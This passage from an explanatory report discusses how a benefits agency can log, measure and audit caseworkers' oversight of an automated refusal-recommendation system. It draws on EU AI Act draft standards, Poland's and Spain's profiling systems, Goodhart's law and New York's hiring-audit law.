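The agency must also look for missed escalations. If experienced staff examine 200 of the remaining 1,700 applications and find four that needed a person, the agent probably missed about 34, though anything from 9 to 86 is plausible. If it missed 34, it escalated 120 of the 154 applications that needed a person, or 78%. A supplier could raise the share of escalations that are necessary to 90% by making the agent escalate only the most obvious problems, so if the agency tightens that target, it should also limit the number of missed cases.

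## Monitoring in use and proving compliance

In the agency's test, caseworkers caught 60 of 100 wrong refusals, but that result covers only the days of the test. The agency also needs to know how they perform in an ordinary month, and to have evidence that an auditor or a court can examine years later. Both depend on what the system records while people use it.

### What to log

For each recommended refusal, the log should contain at least the system's proposal, the caseworker's decision, the time taken and the reason.

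| Entry | Detail worth keeping | What the agency can find out |
|---|---|---|
| System's proposal | The recommendation, the reasons on the screen and the software version | Which applicants a faulty update affected |
| Caseworker's decision | Grant or refusal, for accepted recommendations as well as overrides | Where caseworkers disagree with the system |
| Time | When the caseworker opened the case and each document, and when they decided | Whether they could have read the payslip |
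| Reason | A choice from a short list, plus a sentence | Which errors the supplier should fix first |

The errors that reach applicants are all among the recommendations to refuse that staff accepted. Agencies are likely to neglect the reasons for accepting a recommendation, though, because overrides seem to need more explanation. Writing one line for each of about 1,845 acceptances a month, at 30 seconds each, would take about 15 hours. It would also slightly reduce the difference in effort between accepting and overriding.

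Two drafts cover logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes the technique. In the version that CEN circulated as *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include a timestamp, the source, an event type code, the data and a severity level. A user override is one example of an event. The system's operation, automated monitoring or human oversight can trigger logging. The provider has to justify its criteria for choosing events, specify how the system interacts with the people who control it, and state what happens when the log runs out of memory.

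The European draft, prEN 18229-1, relates logging to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) attributes the division of work between the international and European standards to an agreement between the two bodies not to develop the same standard twice. Under the European draft, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation at the deployer. An event can also be an expected change that doesn't happen, so the agency could log every refusal that a caseworker accepted without opening any documents.

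The draft defines traceability as the ability of an authority or the provider to reconstruct from the logs whether the system worked like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This is narrower than what the agency needs, because a log could meet the definition even in a month when caseworkers accepted every wrong refusal.

The draft would help applicants by requiring providers to plan, where harm is irreversible, for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. If the agency wrongly refuses someone in January and she loses her flat in May, her lawyer may ask for the log the following spring. An agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted it by then.

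Neither document is finished. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith, and prEN 18229-1 went out for comment on 28 May. The European editions are planned for publication in mid-2027, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to benefits systems. Suppliers can use the drafts as a guide now, but following them does not give a presumption of compliance.

Detailed logs also record how fast each caseworker works. The international draft requires organisations to identify their privacy requirements and protect information according to who uses it and why. An analyst looking for patterns can work without names, and a manager who wants to rank staff by speed should have no access to the logs.

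### Reading the override rate

In a month that matches the test, caseworkers override 155 of 2,000 recommended refusals, or 7.75%. This rate looks healthy on a dashboard because it is somewhat above the system's 5% error rate.

If the caseworkers stopped reading and overrode 7.75% of the refusals at random, the dashboard would still show an override rate of 7.75%. They would catch about eight of the 100 wrong refusals and overturn about 147 correct ones.

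| | Tested caseworkers | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 155 | 155 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 60 | About 8 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 95 | About 147 |
| Wrong refusals that reach applicants | 40 | About 92 |

A very low override rate is more informative, provided the agency knows roughly how often the system is wrong. Caseworkers can't catch more errors than they make overrides, so

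detection rate ≤ override rate / error rate.

If reviewers override 1% of recommendations and 5% of all recommendations are wrong, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. If they override 7.75%, they could have caught every error.

### Reviewing a random sample again

To estimate the detection rate, the agency needs experienced staff to decide some cases again without seeing the system's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. Software should pick these cases at random after the caseworkers have decided them, so that nobody can take extra care over the cases that will be checked.

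It makes sense to treat overridden and accepted refusals separately. The staff can review all 155 overrides and one in five of the 1,845 acceptances, which is 369 cases. Suppose they confirm 60 of the overrides and find eight wrong refusals among the acceptances. Since they looked at a fifth of those, caseworkers probably missed about 8 × 5 = 40 in all, and the estimated detection rate is

60 / (60 + 40) = 60%.

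Because the estimate is based on only eight cases, the true number of missed refusals could plausibly be between 20 and 75, which puts the detection rate between about 44% and 75%. That is enough to show that the caseworkers are below their 80% target. The same result three months in a row would narrow the range to about 51% to 69%.

Even a few mistakes by the reviewers can distort the estimate. If they wrongly fault 1% of the correct refusals in the sample, they add three or four false discoveries to the eight real ones, and the estimate of missed refusals rises from 40 to nearly 60. A second reviewer should therefore check every case in which the first disagreed with the caseworker.

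At ten minutes per case, the first round takes 87 hours a month, more than a quarter of the time spent on the original reviews. The agency can reduce this work by sampling fewer cases and reporting every three months. It can use the same sample to look for people who were wrongly refused but never appealed.

### Two systems that people rarely overruled

Poland introduced automated profiling of unemployed people in 2014. A clerk at a job centre interviewed each person and entered the answers, and a computer assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system in 2015. Explanations for this included lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's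 Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished profiling in 2019.

Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level, which influences how much protection the woman gets. Officers could raise the calculated level, but the Eticas Foundation reported in 2022, after an external audit, that they kept it in 95% of cases. In 2024 The New York Times described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

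These figures resemble what one would expect if people were approving whatever the computer produced. They could also reflect careful oversight, because careful overseers of a system that is right 99% of the time will change about 1% of its outputs. A Polish clerk who wanted a different profile could also have entered an answer differently, which a count of overrides would not include.

The 55 killings can't show whether the ratings were accurate either. Killings are rare compared with assessments, so if most women received low ratings, some of the victims would have had low ratings even under a fairly accurate system. To judge the ratings, one would need to know how many women received each rating and how many of them were attacked again. Even that comparison would be distorted, because women with high ratings got more protection, which may have prevented attacks that the system had correctly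 predicted.

The missing evidence is an independent assessment of a random sample. Experienced Polish counsellors could have interviewed some of the same people without seeing the computed profile. If they had chosen a different profile in 2% of cases, a low override rate would have been unremarkable, but if they had disagreed in 20%, clerks would have corrected at most one in 20 of the doubtful profiles. Specialists in domestic violence could assess a sample of VioGén files in the same way. The specialists may disagree among themselves about profiles and risk levels, though, and how often they do limits how precisely anyone can measure the overseers' performance.

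So these override rates are a strong reason to investigate, and the authorities could have investigated with data they were able to collect.

### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose the head of the agency reads about Poland and orders caseworkers to override at least 5% of recommended refusals. The caseworkers would have met this quota in April, even though they let every wrong refusal through. A caseworker who is three overrides short on the last day of the month will look for three cases where a grant would attract no attention. An upper limit on overrides has the opposite effect, since a caseworker who has reached it will let a doubtful refusal stand.

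A minimum review time is just as easy to meet. If the software blocks the decision button for five minutes, a caseworker can open a case and make a phone call while waiting, or keep four cases open at once, and the log will show four five-minute reviews. If the agency also requires caseworkers to open the payslip, they can do so without reading it.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. When caseworkers took as long as each case needed, review time was a useful clue to whether they were reading it. Once they have to log ten minutes per case, a ten-minute entry no longer shows that anyone was reading.

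The supplier can distort the figures too. If its contract includes a bonus for a low override rate, it can earn the bonus by making the system more accurate or, for less money, by writing explanations that sound more convincing.

The agency can still use the time stamps and override rates to decide where to look, as long as nobody's pay or promotion depends on them. It should set targets for the results of the random re-reviews, because caseworkers can hardly improve those without finding more errors. If average review times rise from three minutes to ten but the re-reviews still point to 40 missed refusals a month, caseworkers are probably just leaving cases open on their screens for longer.

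Re-reviews are harder to manipulate, but reviewers who are friendly with the caseworkers may hesitate to fault them. The agency can have staff from another office do some of the reviews and can include a few cases with known correct answers to test the reviewers.

### The evidence file

An evidence file connects each requirement to the proof that the system meets it. The supplier provides the technical documentation, which under the AI Act must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The agency should add its limit of 20 wrong refusals and the reasons for it, the names and training of overseers, the results of tests and re-reviews, and how it responded to bad results. An auditor will learn more from a record of a failed test, the change made to the screen and the second test than from good results alone.

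The supplier must keep its documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, while the agency must keep its logs for only six months. An authority that investigates after three years may therefore find a full description of the override button but no record of how anyone used it. The agency should keep at least its monthly totals and re-review results for as long as the supplier keeps the documentation.

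EN 18286 covers how a supplier manages design, testing, changes, monitoring after release and serious incidents. The October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, defines quality as compliance with the rules that apply to the provider. Unlike the definition in the general quality standard ISO 9001, this one doesn't include customers' expectations. Smith remarks in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this surprises many people. A supplier with an excellent quality management system can therefore still sell a product that caseworkers find exhausting to use.

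The draft's distinction between verification and validation is useful for oversight. Verification shows with objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements, and validation also shows that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The supplier can verify that an override takes effect before the letter goes out. Validation would take an experiment with people to show that caseworkers can protect applicants from wrong refusals, given this override, these explanations and the time available.

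Under the draft, providers can demonstrate compliance through cited harmonised standards, common specifications from the Commission, other standards, or their own technical solutions. Since no standard on oversight has been cited yet, a provider must use one of the other routes and document why its measures are sufficient. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system does not prove compliance by itself. Smith reports that the EU's AI Office found in 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the 2026 amendment also simplified documentation for small and some medium-sized companies, so a small provider's file may be less detailed.

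### Who checks the file

For most high-risk systems, including those for benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration. Notified bodies, which member states authorise to assess compliance, mainly assess certain biometric systems and products whose own safety laws require outside assessment. The European standard on assessing conformity, prEN 18285, was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

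Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and the supplier knows its product best, but the supplier also has the most to lose from an unfavourable result. An outside assessor would be more independent, but would still examine the supplier's system and paperwork rather than how the agency's caseworkers use the system when they are busy. The agency can partly address this in its contract by making payment depend on a pre-launch test of whether its own staff catch errors planted in the system's output.

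### When to test again

A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition covers only changes to the AI system, so it leaves out some of the changes that matter most for oversight.

| Change | Substantial modification? | What the agency should test again |
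|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Likely, unless the first assessment covered it | The system's errors, overall and by group, and whether caseworkers catch the new kinds |
| The supplier redesigns the screen | Possibly, if it affects oversight | Detection and false override rates |
| Five of the 12 caseworkers leave | No | Detection and false override rates of the new team |
| The caseload rises from eight to twelve a day | No | Both rates at the new caseload |

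Suppose all 12 caseworkers had learned to catch 80% of wrong refusals, but the newcomers who replaced five of them catch only 50%. The team's detection rate falls to 67.5%, and more than 32 wrong refusals a month reach applicants instead of 20. The software is unchanged and the supplier's declaration remains valid. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* notes that prEN 18229-1 distinguishes changes inside the system from changes in external factors such as its users, so the agency has some support for recording staff turnover as an event.

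A retest may be needed even when the model improves. If a new model halves the number of wrong refusals, each caseworker will see about four a month instead of eight and may become less alert. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The agency could decide in advance to retest after every model update, whenever a quarter of the team has changed, and at least once a year.

### New York's audit law

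New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is much more exact than anything in Article 14. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio compares selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has therefore met its audit duty, although it may be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

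To study how employers responded to the law, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Although they found audits for under 5% of the employers, this doesn't show that the rest broke the law. Some may have used no such tool. Others could decide that theirs fell outside the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, requiring that the tool's output be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a human conclusion.

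An employer can therefore avoid the audit by pointing to a recruiter who makes the final choice, no matter how closely that recruiter follows the score. Laux and Ruschemeier worried about the same weakness in the AI Act's exemption for systems that only prepare a human assessment.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

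The department accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, which could bring more active enforcement. That would not remove the ambiguity Wright and colleagues found, because outsiders still could not tell an employer with no duty to publish from one that ignores the duty. The city could address this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, to publish the reason. Inspectors could then randomly sample those declarations and ask to see how often recruiters chose someone the tool had ranked low.
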